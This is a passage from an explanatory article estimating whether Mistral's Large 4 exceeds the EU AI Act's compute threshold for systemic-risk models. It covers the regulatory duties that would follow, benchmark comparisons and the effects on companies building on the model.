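Reinforcement learning also counts toward the total, including the computing that generates the model's practice attempts. Deutscher reports that these attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day and that Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, which comes to roughly 8 × 10^21 operations a day. Three weeks of this would add less than 2 percent of the threshold, and a hundred days would add about 8 percent, so reinforcement learning would matter only if the main run had ended just below the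 threshold.

Large 4's training compute is more likely than not above 10^25 operations. Mistral knows the real figure, but the margin is too small for an outsider to be sure. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent and expects developers to document how they made them.

### What the classification would mean

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Protecting the model against theft has little use once anyone can download the weights, but the other duties still apply.

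Mistral could argue in its notification that Large 4 falls short of the most advanced models and so does not belong in the category. The general scores support this. KIberblick lists Large 4 at 26 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Large 4 scored 19.7 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, against 46 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

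Cybersecurity is the weak point in that argument. At the preview, Mistral advertised that Large 4 was among the top five models on the Cyber Index. It also claimed the highest score of any model, 82 percent, on a test of reproducing and then repairing real software flaws. Maier objects that Large 4 leads on this test partly because several leading closed models refuse the task and score near zero. That is a fair criticism of Mistral's marketing, but for a regulator concerned about misuse, a capable model that agrees to reproduce a flaw may be a greater risk than a better one that refuses.

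If the Commission accepted Mistral's arguments, the extra duties would end when it told the company of its decision. If it rejected them, the duties would apply from when the model passed the threshold, so Mistral could not gain time by contesting the classification.

Mistral does not appear to have said publicly whether it has notified the Commission or whether it considers Large 4 a model with systemic risk. Before the release, Mistral tested the model with security firms and state authorities, and these tests resemble what the Act requires for such models. But Mistral did not describe them as a legal obligation, and a careful developer might run the same tests without being required to.

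The service-provider condition may not have added to Mistral's obligations under the AI Act. If Large 4 is above the threshold and the Commission keeps it in the category, Mistral would have had to produce all the documentation even under Apache 2.0. If the model is below the threshold, the condition means Mistral loses an exemption from two kinds of paperwork, a small loss compared with the possible income from hosts. In either case, Mistral has to publish a summary of the training content.

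Companies that build on Large 4 may even benefit, because Mistral owes them separate documentation that it would not have owed if the model had qualified for the exemption. For example, a legal-software company that puts the model into its product can expect documentation on the model's abilities and limits, how to integrate it, and what type of data it was trained on.

A company that trains a model further rarely becomes responsible for these duties itself. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the changes are significant, and suggest a threshold of more than a third of the computing used for the original. If Large 4 took 10^25 operations, a consultancy training it on insurance documents with eight GPUs, at the speed assumed above, would need about 13 years to reach that threshold.
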